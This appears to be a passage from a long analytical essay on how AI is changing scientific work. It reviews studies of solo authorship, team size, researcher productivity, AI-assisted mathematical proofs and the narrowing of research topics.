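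| Quarter | Solo share in 2025 | Solo share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| April to June | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| July to September | 11.1% | 17.0% |

Each of the first three quarters of 2025 was below that year's average, so the last quarter must have been above it, at roughly 12 percent. The rise therefore seems to have begun around the end of 2025.

Growth in computer science does not explain the increase. Computer scientists seldom publish alone, so their growing share of arXiv papers has been lowering the overall share of solo papers for years. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the solo share rose in all eight of arXiv's main subject areas.

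Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, found a similar date with a different method. Contaldi tracked the monthly share of solo papers in four fields, excluding papers also listed under computer science, and looked for when that share departed from its earlier trend. The best-fitting dates were September 2025 in mathematics, November 2025 in quantitative biology and December 2025 in condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. Experimental particle physics had no such break in 2025 or 2026. The growth columns in the table compare January to September 2026 with the same months of 2025.

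| Field | Solo share, 2022 to late 2025 | Solo share, September 2026 | Growth in solo papers | Growth in joint papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28.8% | 37.7% | 70% | 33% |
| Condensed matter | 7.6% | 11.8% | 71% | 13% |
| Quantitative biology | 11.7% | 16.9% | 44% | −9% |
| Experimental particle physics | 23.6% | 19.9% | 28% | 6% |

(Solo papers in particle physics had fallen by 11 percent the year before, so over two years they grew more slowly than joint ones.)

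The number of joint papers also rose, except in quantitative biology. In September 2026 mathematicians posted 3,049 solo papers, up from 1,142 a year earlier, and 5,154 joint papers, up from 2,803. A mathematician who used to write two joint papers a year may now write two joint papers and one alone, which raises the solo share without reducing collaboration. In quantitative biology, solo papers seem more likely to have replaced joint ones, since joint papers fell while solo papers rose, but Contaldi did not investigate why joint papers fell.

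Matsui dates the change to late 2022, three years earlier than the arXiv studies. Much of this disagreement comes from what each counts as a change. On Alsudais's yearly figures, arXiv's solo share fell by about 1.0 point a year from 2018 to 2021 and by about 0.5 a year from 2022 to 2025. Under Matsui's method, this slowdown would count as a positive change of half a point in 2022, even though the share kept falling until 2024. The earlier decline seems to have slowed in the early 2020s, and a separate, steep rise seems to have begun on arXiv in late 2025.

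### Are teams getting smaller?

Solo papers are a minority in most fields, so AI could also affect collaboration by shrinking teams, for example from seven people to six. In *PLOS ONE*, the journal whose contribution statements Bianchini and Coroama examined, the average joint paper had 6.62 authors in 2018 and 2019 and 6.23 in 2024 and 2025. The decline came from new combinations of people, while the average size of groups that had published together before in exactly the same line-up rose from 4.19 authors to 4.85.

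AI may have replaced co-authors who helped with English. Ben-Zion, Cohen and Davidovitch (2026), in *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, divided 109,393 *PLOS ONE* articles by whether the first author worked in a mainly English-speaking country. Between 2022 and 2025, the average number of authors stayed at 6.61 on articles from English-speaking countries and fell from 6.54 to 6.06 on articles from other countries. The share of articles from other countries with at least one co-author from an English-speaking country also fell, from 17.8 percent in 2019 to 12.2 percent in 2025.

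The smaller teams may also reflect a change in where the papers came from. In the same data, Asian institutions accounted for about half of the second group's papers in 2022 and 65 percent in 2025. If papers from Asia tend to have fewer authors, this shift would lower the average team size even if no team shrank, and the analysis of team size did not adjust for region. The loss of English-speaking co-authors is harder to explain this way because it occurred in every region. Ben-Zion and colleagues also consider political tension between the United States and China, but that would not obviously affect papers from Africa or Latin America.

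Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, estimated how much of each paper's text an LLM had modified. They then matched papers with strong signs of AI use to papers with weak signs in the same journal and discipline, by authors with similar records. In the PLOS journals, the papers with strong signs averaged 5.81 authors and the others 6.07. In *Nature* and its sister journals the gap was nearly identical, at 8.50 against 8.76, but there were far fewer papers and the difference could be due to chance.

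A quarter of an author is a small difference, and the causation could run in either direction. AI might let a team manage with fewer people, or small teams might use AI because they have nobody to edit their writing. The study also excluded solo papers, where it should be easiest to see whether AI is replacing coauthors.

Funding applications suggest the opposite. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied proposals to a large international funder, including ones it rejected. Projects that planned to use AI had larger teams, spent more of their budgets on people and took on a wider range of tasks. This gives some support to the view that AI reorganises teams without replacing them. However, ambitious projects may be more likely both to use AI and to need more people, as may also be the case with economists' research assistants. A project built around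 AI may also need to hire someone who understands it. Finally, team sizes in proposals include people the team hopes to employ, so they are not directly comparable with author lists on papers, which show who received credit.

Fourie found no effect of AI on team size through 2025. He followed 2,279 senior researchers through 36,186 preprints and scored how much of each person's earlier work was physical, such as laboratory or field work. Fourie's model predicts that AI should at first enlarge the teams of desk-based researchers faster than the teams of those who do physical work. The test detected no such difference, even in provisional data to June 2026.

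This is consistent with the rise in solo papers on arXiv. Fourie compared researchers within the same field and month, so the test would not have detected an equal shift toward writing alone among all mathematicians. The study also followed people who were already running projects by 2019. Contaldi attributes about two-thirds of the past year's growth in mathematics papers to a larger number of authors, many of whom would not be in Fourie's sample.

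### Other explanations

The halt that Matsui found came soon after ChatGPT's release, perhaps too soon for ChatGPT to have caused it. Journals often take months to publish a paper, so researchers had written many of the papers published in early 2023 before they could have used ChatGPT. When Matsui left out everything from November 2022 to June 2023, the estimated change for all fields fell only from 1.7 to 1.4 points a year, but the estimate became so uncertain that no change was barely possible. Delay is much less of a problem on arXiv, where a paper can appear within days.

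The pandemic could explain the halt if large teams had rushed to publish on COVID-19 and then dispersed. In that case, the fields whose solo share dropped most in the pandemic should have recovered most. Matsui found that chemistry dropped sharply and did not recover, while mathematics did not drop but still had one of the largest changes in 2022. Medicine and immunology did not lead the recovery either. But the fall in 2022 was unusually steep, so almost any ordinary year after it would have looked like an improvement. The pandemic is not a serious explanation for the rise that began in late 2025.

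Changes in the catalogue are a bigger problem for Matsui's result. OpenAlex lost one of its main sources at the end of 2021 and revised how it identifies authors in 2023. In journals and conferences that published throughout the period, the solo share went from falling by 1.18 points a year to falling by 0.42. This estimated change of 0.75 points a year is less than half the full figure. So the slowdown looks real, but the solo share kept falling in these journals and conferences.

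The arXiv figures are more reliable. Recent papers might look solo only because their authors had not yet added colleagues, so Alsudais compared copies of the arXiv catalogue from different years. Of 435,268 solo papers in the April 2022 copy, only 511 had gained an author by April 2026.

People may also be posting more bad papers, since AI makes them easy to write and a bad paper does not need a co-author. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers. In mathematics, the number of authors with more than five papers in a month rose from 3 to 53, but most of the growth came from people with one or two. Several thousand people could still each have posted one poor paper. None of these studies judged the quality of the new solo papers, so the possibility that many are poor is probably the most serious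 objection to treating them as research that once needed a team.

The new limit will also make later figures harder to interpret. As Alsudais points out, a submission counts only against the person who uploads it, so three co-authors can post six papers a month between them, while someone working alone can post two. A fall in the solo share after October may just mean that people have added co-authors who can upload papers for them.

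Finally, a solo paper may have had plenty of human help. A colleague who once became a co-author for fixing the English or running a regression might now be thanked in the acknowledgements or not mentioned at all. Economists who disclosed AI use thanked more research assistants than before, so having fewer authors doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people worked on a paper. Bianchini and Coroama's contribution statements cover only named authors, so they can't show how much help came from others. Finding out would require comparing the acknowledgements of solo and joint papers over time.

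### What links the rise to AI

The timing of the arXiv rise is the best evidence that AI is involved. In the last months of 2025, several companies released models that could complete long tasks, including writing and running code, with little supervision. Solo papers increased at about the same time, and the total number of papers outside computer science rose above its trend within a few months. Contaldi found no comparable jump in papers outside computer science after the release of ChatGPT. If AI is the cause, help with writing was apparently not enough to produce the rise, which came when models could carry out much of a project.

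The differences between fields also fit, up to a point. Mathematicians can do their whole job at a desk, unlike experimental particle physicists. But the comparison is imperfect because some apparent solo papers in particle physics could be the work of large collaborations. Alsudais notes that some papers carry only the name of a collaboration, such as ATLAS, which a computer counts as one author although thousands of people may have contributed.

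Two other findings fit less well. In a survey that Contaldi cites, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI coding tool in early 2026, yet their field had the largest increase in papers. Contaldi argues that the effect depends on how well the tools handle a field's main task, and mathematicians may prefer a chatbot to a coding tool. Matsui also found that in 2024 joint papers contained more LLM-modified text than solo papers in every arXiv field examined. This suggests that people working alone did not use AI the most for writing, though they may have used it more for analysis, which this method cannot detect.

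None of these studies observed the same scientists before and after they started using AI, which would be necessary to show that AI led them to work alone. Alsudais suggests tracking individuals this way, or asking them why they published without co-authors.

Researchers doing such a study would need to ask who, if anyone, would have written each paper without AI. For Contaldi's own paper, Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the statistics, drew the figures and wrote the first draft in under four hours, with about 60 interactions from Contaldi, the only author. Contaldi estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. Without Claude, a student might have done it and become a co-author, Contaldi might have done it alone, or nobody might have written the paper.

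## Whether scientists who use AI achieve more

Contaldi finished a paper in an afternoon with Claude. A scientist who could do this regularly ought to achieve more, but that depends on what we count as achievement. She might publish more papers, save time, or reach a result she could not have reached otherwise, and one of these can happen without the others. For example, she might save a day a week but not spend it on research, or publish twice as many papers without saying anything new in the extra ones.

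### More papers

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compared scientists' output before and after they began using LLMs. It used about 2.1 million preprints posted on three servers between January 2018 and June 2024.

Nobody had recorded which authors used an LLM, so the researchers inferred it from the wording of abstracts. They counted how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts, and counted again. They treated a later abstract as probably LLM-assisted if its vocabulary looked more like the rewritten abstracts than the originals, and they dated an author's adoption from the first such paper. They then compared adopters with similar authors who had not adopted, leaving out papers on AI because that field was growing quickly.

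| Server | Main fields | Gain in preprints, all adopters | Gain, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 52.9% | 89.3% |
| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 59.8% | 88.9% |

For someone who posts two preprints a year, a gain of 36 percent means about two extra preprints every three years.

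Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries gained less, with increases ranging from 23.7 percent on arXiv to 46.2 percent on SSRN. Names are a crude guide to who finds English difficult, but the pattern makes sense if LLMs mainly saved people the work of writing in a second language. It also fits the loss of English-speaking co-authors in the *PLOS ONE* data.

### Who adopts first

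Scientists who use AI may publish more because productive people are the first to adopt new tools. Kusumegi and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing each author with their own earlier record, so someone who has always written ten papers a year does not count as evidence that AI increases output.

That comparison doesn't help if people adopt AI when they are about to become more productive anyway. Suppose a biologist finishes all her experiments in March, then writes three papers that spring and uses ChatGPT for the first time to tidy the English. In the data, her output rises when she starts using an LLM, but it rose because she had finished her experiments.

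The researchers' method of detecting adoption makes this worse, because an author has to post a paper to count as an adopter. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of abstracts written without AI. The chance of being counted as an adopter by mistake is then 5 percent for an author who posts one paper and 40 percent for an author who posts ten. The detector also can't identify which co-author used the LLM. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge these problems and found a gain under several other methods of detection, but they don't treat their figures as proof that AI caused it. Selection is an even bigger worry for simple comparisons between users and non-users, such as the threefold difference in output in an analysis of 41 million papers.

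Contaldi found that the total number of arXiv papers outside computer science did not jump after ChatGPT came out. This and the reported gain among adopters could both be right if few authors had adopted AI by mid-2024. If 15 percent of authors each wrote 36 percent more, the total would rise by only about 5 percent, which would be easy to miss when spread over a year and a half. But the total would also look flat if AI had caused none of the gain. I would guess that AI caused some of it, since making it easier to write in a foreign language should produce at least a few more papers.

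### Good writing as a sign of good research

More preprints mean more research only if the extra ones are about as good as the others. To examine this, Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex the writing was, using the length of sentences and words. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if people wrote them without an LLM, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

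The likely reason is that complex, polished prose used to take effort, and people who took care over their sentences had often taken care over their experiments. An LLM can write such prose about anything. An editor who still screens papers by their prose will therefore let through some weak ones and may reject a good one written in plain English.

Reviewers may also mark a paper down because it sounds like a chatbot, even if the research is fine, in which case the reversal partly reflects their irritation with the style. But if LLM-assisted papers really are weaker, the gain in output shrinks quickly. An author who posts ten preprints a year and publishes half of them has 5 publications. If she posts 36 percent more preprints and still publishes half, she has 6.8. If her success rate falls to 37 percent, referees have more to read but she still publishes only about 5 papers.

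### Time saved

Codreanu and colleagues surveyed scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of this time back into research. Nearly half used some form of AI every day. Google, which sells Gemini, ran the study with Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

A scientist who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week does 40 hours' work in 33. If she spends the other seven equally productively, she gets about 21 percent more done. The seven-hour figure is also roughly consistent with OpenAI's survey, in which scientists thought AI made them 1.9 times as fast. At that speed, a person saves seven hours by using AI for tasks that would otherwise take about 15 hours a week, which is believable.

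The two surveys agree but could both be wrong, and an experiment supports Glynn's doubts about how well people judge their own productivity. In early 2025 METR, whose measurements of software tasks Fourie used, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Those tools are long out of date, and today's would presumably do much better, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to time people's work as well as survey them.

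Even an accurate estimate of hours saved would not measure how much more a laboratory discovers. Scientists in the Google survey reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and said they spent a lot of time verifying AI's output. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI raises the number the laboratory produces from ten to fifteen, after a year it will have 60 untested hypotheses and will have run no more experiments than it would have without AI.

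It could still benefit by testing the best ten of every fifteen ideas, but someone would have to pick them well. In the Procter & Gamble experiment, people with AI were worse at picking their own best idea. The time AI saves may be most valuable to scientists who spend it deciding what to test.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides better evidence that AI can help people reach results they would not have reached otherwise. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can be from a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628, an error of about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million cannot exceed about 550, and similar limits apply to all larger numbers.

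On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had still expected to wait until about 2035. In July their forecasts had pointed to the 2040s. The proof came about nine years earlier than the later forecast, though forecasts are a weak substitute for a control group.

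Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to work on since he was a student. He saw that two very different ideas already worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

The proof comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, counting the solutions of certain equations. He constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 solutions. If the polynomial is zero ten times over at each solution, as (*x* − 2)^10 is at *x* = 2, there can be at most 100. This repetition is called multiplicity, and it is hard to find anything like it among the whole numbers.

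Alpöge and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain √*X* links long for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would use a thousand links. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He said he knew little about some of the mathematics involved, so Claude contributed ideas and specialist knowledge as well as carrying out the work.

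The work took less than six weeks. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI had announced, so a rival company's work was part of it too.

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean code. The people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified it as correct the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that the library already contained a correct statement of the hypothesis, that Alpöge's code ran without errors and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted every step. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and reported no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

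It is harder to tell how much the proof depended on Alpöge. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that it needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's account supports the first claim, but the second is a guess, because there is no record of anyone having Claude attempt the problem alone.

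### An algorithm found without help

A month earlier, a model had been left to work on a different famous problem. 3-SAT is the task of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables, such as "Either Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays at home." Trying every choice takes 2^*n* attempts, a 31-digit number for 100 variables. Computer scientists had found faster methods, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the exponent must always grow in proportion to *n*.

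Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. If the exponent were √*n*, for example, going from 100 variables to 400 would raise it from 10 to 20, instead of from 100 to 400. (The real exponent is different.) The algorithm also counts how many choices of values satisfy the conditions, which is harder than deciding whether any do.

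An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. It produced 14 million tokens, or very roughly ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result has a Lean proof. The site hosting the paper labels the paper's text as primarily AI-generated and lists human understanding of it as "some parts".

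Both results came from inside Anthropic, which builds Claude, and the 3-SAT result relied on a model that was unavailable outside the company. A mathematician with an ordinary subscription should therefore not expect the same results.

### When "collaborator" is the wrong word

Calling Claude a collaborator rather than a tool seems right for the Riemann proof. Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas to the argument and built on each other's work, and Claude supplied the step that Alpöge most admired.

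Claude found the 3-SAT algorithm alone, so "collaboration" describes only the writing. The researchers who joined afterwards were, if anything, Claude's assistants. They handled the writing, as Hardy did for Littlewood, though Hardy was a great mathematician who could also have helped with the argument.

One way to decide whether an AI system is a collaborator is to ask what would have been lost without each partner. There might have been no Riemann proof in 2026 without Alpöge, but there would still have been a 3-SAT algorithm without Anthropic's researchers, though in a worse paper. By this test, the answer depends on the project, and the same model can be an assistant on one project and work alone on another.

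Understanding also matters. Human specialists who write a paper together often don't follow each other's parts, but normally someone on the team understands each part. Alpöge released the Riemann proof before he had mastered all of it. The head of a large laboratory can direct a project without knowing its details, but she relies on being able to ask someone who knows them. Alpöge can ask Claude, and Lean guarantees that the steps are valid, which may be enough if he only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

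### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao, one of the 25, also posted it on his blog. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

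The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to require a new method, which other mathematicians then spent years giving talks about, simplifying and linking to older ideas, until a student could learn it from a textbook. If AI can solve such a problem by a method that nobody can follow, the solution no longer guarantees any of this. They also worry that companies rush to announce results without properly writing up the ideas or citing the people whose work they used.

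Good prose lost its value as a sign of good research in much the same way. Both signs had been useful because they were hard to produce without the qualities they indicated.

The Riemann proof is a good test of the objection. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, a few days after the release, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought the proof too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version was about 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge's figure of over 250,000 was a joke. At a hundred pages a day, 60,000 pages would take more than a year and a half to read.

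People then began to make sense of the proof, mostly with AI. According to McBurnett, a group at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 300,000 lines, some 58 times shorter than the original, and the company Axiom extended the method to a wider version of the hypothesis, though its result still depends on three published theorems. Rubinstein directed several models in writing a 265-page guide, which breaks the main step into thirteen statements in more familiar terms but does not yet prove them. All this happened within ten days, which suggests that the medallists were right that a solution can arrive without understanding, but too pessimistic about how long understanding would take.

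AI also helped to check an attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. He had spent more than a decade on the 940-page draft. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. No journal could have refereed it so thoroughly in the same time.

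*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) replies to the medallists. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have long relied on theorems they have not fully digested. For example, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the point, but notes that universities have always rewarded people for producing papers, so he finds it strange to blame machines for being good at it.

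Doğan's reply seems better. Nguyen is right that people can use a theorem they don't understand, but the mathematicians who proved the classification at least understood their own parts. If departments keep counting theorems, a young mathematician who spends a year explaining Claude's proof will lose out to one who spends it asking Claude for ten more.

### Results that need a laboratory

An AI system can propose a drug or a material in seconds, but somebody has to make it and see what it does.

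In a widely reported 2024 paper, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that scientists at a large materials laboratory discovered 44 percent more materials with AI. MIT said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data or in the truth of the research, so the figure is not evidence that AI helps scientists discover more.

A better case comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which reported in February 2026 that they had connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run largely by robots. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells, which involves mixing the machinery that cells use to build proteins with the right chemicals. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the robots made them and measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the measurements to choose the next batch. After more than 36,000 mixtures,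 the cost of making the protein was about 40 percent below the previous lowest.

The saving is stronger evidence than a survey answer because the robots made the protein and measured it. But the experiment used one protein and one production system, and the recipe may not work as well for others. A conventional optimisation program with the same robots and 36,000 tries might also have found a cheaper mixture, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving is due to GPT-5 rather than the robots.

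Claude needed no experiments to find its 3-SAT algorithm, and a computer could check the proof. GPT-5 needed tens of thousands of physical tests to improve one recipe, even though the goal was to lower its cost, which is easy to measure. A biologist who wants to know why a tumour stops responding to a drug must first work out what to measure.

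## Whether AI makes research more alike

Biologists who don't know what to measure in a tumour can ask an AI system, and most will ask one of a few models trained on much the same papers. Each biologist may get a good suggestion, but if they all get the same one, their field will explore fewer possibilities than if each had thought of something alone. Researchers call this homogenisation, meaning a fall in the variety of questions, methods or ideas across a group.

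Suppose ten laboratories want to stop a tumour from resisting a drug, and an AI system recommends the same approach to all of them, with a 30 percent chance of working. The approach will work for all ten or for none, so the chance that any laboratory succeeds is 30 percent. Now suppose each laboratory tries a different, less promising approach, with only a 15 percent chance of working. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.85^10, or about 20 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80 percent.

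A laboratory that chose differently would halve its own chance of success, so none has much reason to do so. But not every laboratory has to ignore the recommendation. If one follows it and the other nine each try their own approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84 percent.

Variety helps less when the alternatives are poor. If each had a 3 percent chance of working, at least one of ten would work only 26 percent of the time, and the laboratories would do better to all follow the recommendation. Laboratories working on the same approach can also catch each other's mistakes.

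Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser showed the conflict between individual gain and collective loss in a 2024 experiment, published in *Science Advances*, in which people wrote very short stories. Readers rated the stories as more creative when the writers could use ideas from GPT-4, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories were also more like each other. Similarity may be less of a drawback in research than in fiction, because two laboratories that get the same result have at least confirmed it.

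### Wording and methods

Papers can be similar in wording, methods, topics or ideas, and being similar in one doesn't imply being similar in the others. For example, two laboratories that study the same tumour with the same equipment may be testing opposite explanations.

Of the ways AI could make research more alike, similar wording matters least. Kusumegi and colleagues could detect LLM-assisted abstracts because the abstracts shared a vocabulary, so AI has presumably made papers sound more alike. But academic prose was never very varied. Yan and Ni (*AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, 2026) applied a similar detector to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it still flagged some text as machine-written. They attribute this partly to standardised academic writing.

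Similar methods are more worrying, because a method's weaknesses affect every study that uses it. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, had an LLM list the research methods in the abstracts of a catalogue of over 227 million works from 1960 to 2024. Works that used AI as a method concentrated on fewer topics than works that used other methods. They were also more likely to rely on conventional statistical models, and they cited computer science more, but not other fields. Some of the reliance on conventional models may be harmless. For example, a medical paper may include an ordinary regression to check whether a neural network performs better.

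### Forty-one million papers

Most of the worry that AI narrows the range of research topics comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in January 2026 with data up to 2025. It covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, going back to 1980. The researchers left out computer science and mathematics because many papers in those fields develop AI instead of using it.

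The researchers trained a language model called BERT to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. They first trained it on examples from eight AI journals and conferences, then used the resulting model to find other publications full of AI papers, and trained it again on those. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers by hand. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against their labels, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed papers. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

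Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Much of this gap probably reflects differences between the scientists who use AI and those who don't. Hao and colleagues matched scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar citation records until then. By their tenth year, the AI users were publishing only 9.61 percent more papers and receiving 24.45 percent more citations.

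Papers that used AI also had fewer authors, an average of 5.57 compared with 6.90 for papers that did not. Junior scientists (those who had not yet led a project) accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. This fits Wallsten's fear that AI removes the jobs where people learn to do research, though the comparison cannot show that AI replaced anyone.

### How to measure the range of a field

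The study's best-known result is that AI papers cover a 4.63 percent narrower range of subjects than other papers, by a measure called knowledge extent. A program gives each paper 768 coordinates, chosen so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field and averaged their coordinates to find the centre. The knowledge extent is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They did the same for 1,000 papers that did not use AI, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

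With one coordinate instead of 768, four papers at positions 1, 2, 3 and 10 have their centre at 4. The knowledge extent is 6, the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. If only the last paper moved, from 10 to 6, the centre would be at 3 and the knowledge extent would fall to 3. A single unusual paper can decide the result for a whole sample. Hao and colleagues also used a measure that reflects the spread of all the papers, and AI papers were more closely bunched on that measure too. The narrowing appeared in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

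The 4.63 percent is a difference in distance, so it doesn't mean that scientists have abandoned about one topic in twenty. It also doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. If chemists write a hundred AI papers on a popular topic in addition to their existing work, chemistry still covers as wide a range of topics as before, and it narrows only if they drop other work to write them.

AI papers also share a method, and abstracts that all mention neural networks will probably lie closer together than abstracts with no method in common, even if the networks are used to study subjects as different as glaciers and kidneys. Measuring the knowledge extent of papers that share some other tool, such as the electron microscope, would show how much of the gap comes from sharing a method.

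Hao and colleagues think the main cause is that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data. They found almost no relationship between how common AI was in a topic and whether that topic had already been highly cited, disruptive or favoured by funders. But AI was more common in topics whose papers often used words such as "data" and "dataset". That correlation rose from 0.24 in the period up to 2014 to 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 from 2023.

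Counting words is a rough test because AI papers mention data regardless of topic. Still, the explanation is plausible because neural networks need many examples to learn from, and some important questions, such as how a natural phenomenon began, offer few. Agrawal and colleagues similarly expect the returns to AI to differ between biology, which is rich in data, and physics, where unexplained observations are scarce. But data cannot be the whole explanation, since AI papers covered a narrower range even among topics where papers mentioned data about equally often.

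### Lonely crowds

AI papers also led to 22 percent less engagement between scientists, according to Hao and colleagues. They measured engagement by how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite each other. For example, five such papers form ten pairs, and if one paper cites the other in two of those pairs, engagement is 20 percent.

The researchers, including James Evans of the University of Chicago, call the result "lonely crowds". Many scientists gather around a popular AI paper but ignore one another, and may duplicate each other's work without knowing it.

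A more favorable explanation is that an AI paper often introduces a tool, and a botanist and a cancer specialist who both use it have no reason to cite each other. The study's figures fit this explanation, because papers that cited an AI paper ranged slightly further from it (by 3.46 percent) than papers that cited other work ranged from the work they cited.

Hao and colleagues also asked whether subfields with a wider range of topics do better research. Across 252 subfields, knowledge extent had almost no correlation with citations or disruption. They take this as a sign that variety does no harm, but it equally suggests that variety, at least as they measure it, brings no obvious benefit. The ten laboratories illustrate why variety could help a field, but Hao and colleagues' study doesn't show that it has.

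### Most of this AI could not hold a conversation

Hardly any of the AI in the study resembles a collaborator who contributes ideas. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique that dates from 1901, was among the most common methods before 2015. The leading method between 2015 and 2022 was a type of neural network used mainly on images, for tasks such as counting cells in pathology.

The study also misses most use of AI partners, because it identifies AI use from titles and abstracts. A scientist who got every idea in a paper from ChatGPT would count as not using AI if the title and abstract didn't mention it. About 4.8 million of the papers date from 2023 or later, and they show the same patterns, but Hao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. The study is good evidence about how a tool for analysing data can attract people to the same topics, but it leaves open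 whether AI that suggests topics does the same.

### Hypotheses from language models

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, tested LLMs' ideas directly. They contacted scientists about 121,640 of their preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The 6,749 scientists who took part each received hypotheses that LLMs had generated from a puzzle in their own paper. They rated how novel, feasible and probable the hypotheses were, and how willing they would be to pursue them.

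Models that answer immediately tended to suggest similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, suggested hypotheses as varied as those of the human authors. Since the strongest models now reason, this is probably the best evidence that AI need not make ideas more alike. But it comes from comparing the meaning of texts, so two hypotheses that apply the same mechanism to different proteins may look more different than they are.

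All the models were far less likely than people to propose a null hypothesis, meaning here a prediction that an expected effect is absent. If most psychologists believe that screens ruin teenagers' sleep, for example, someone has to suggest that they don't, or the field may spend years refining its estimates of an effect that doesn't exist. Giving the models more information or web access did not close the gap.

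The human authors had an unfair advantage because some may have had early results when they wrote their hypotheses. People rarely propose null hypotheses either, but Bao and colleagues think LLMs exaggerate this bias because they learn from published papers, which mostly report positive results. Failures stay in notebooks and lab conversations, so a colleague who has spent a year failing to find an effect knows something that no model could have read.

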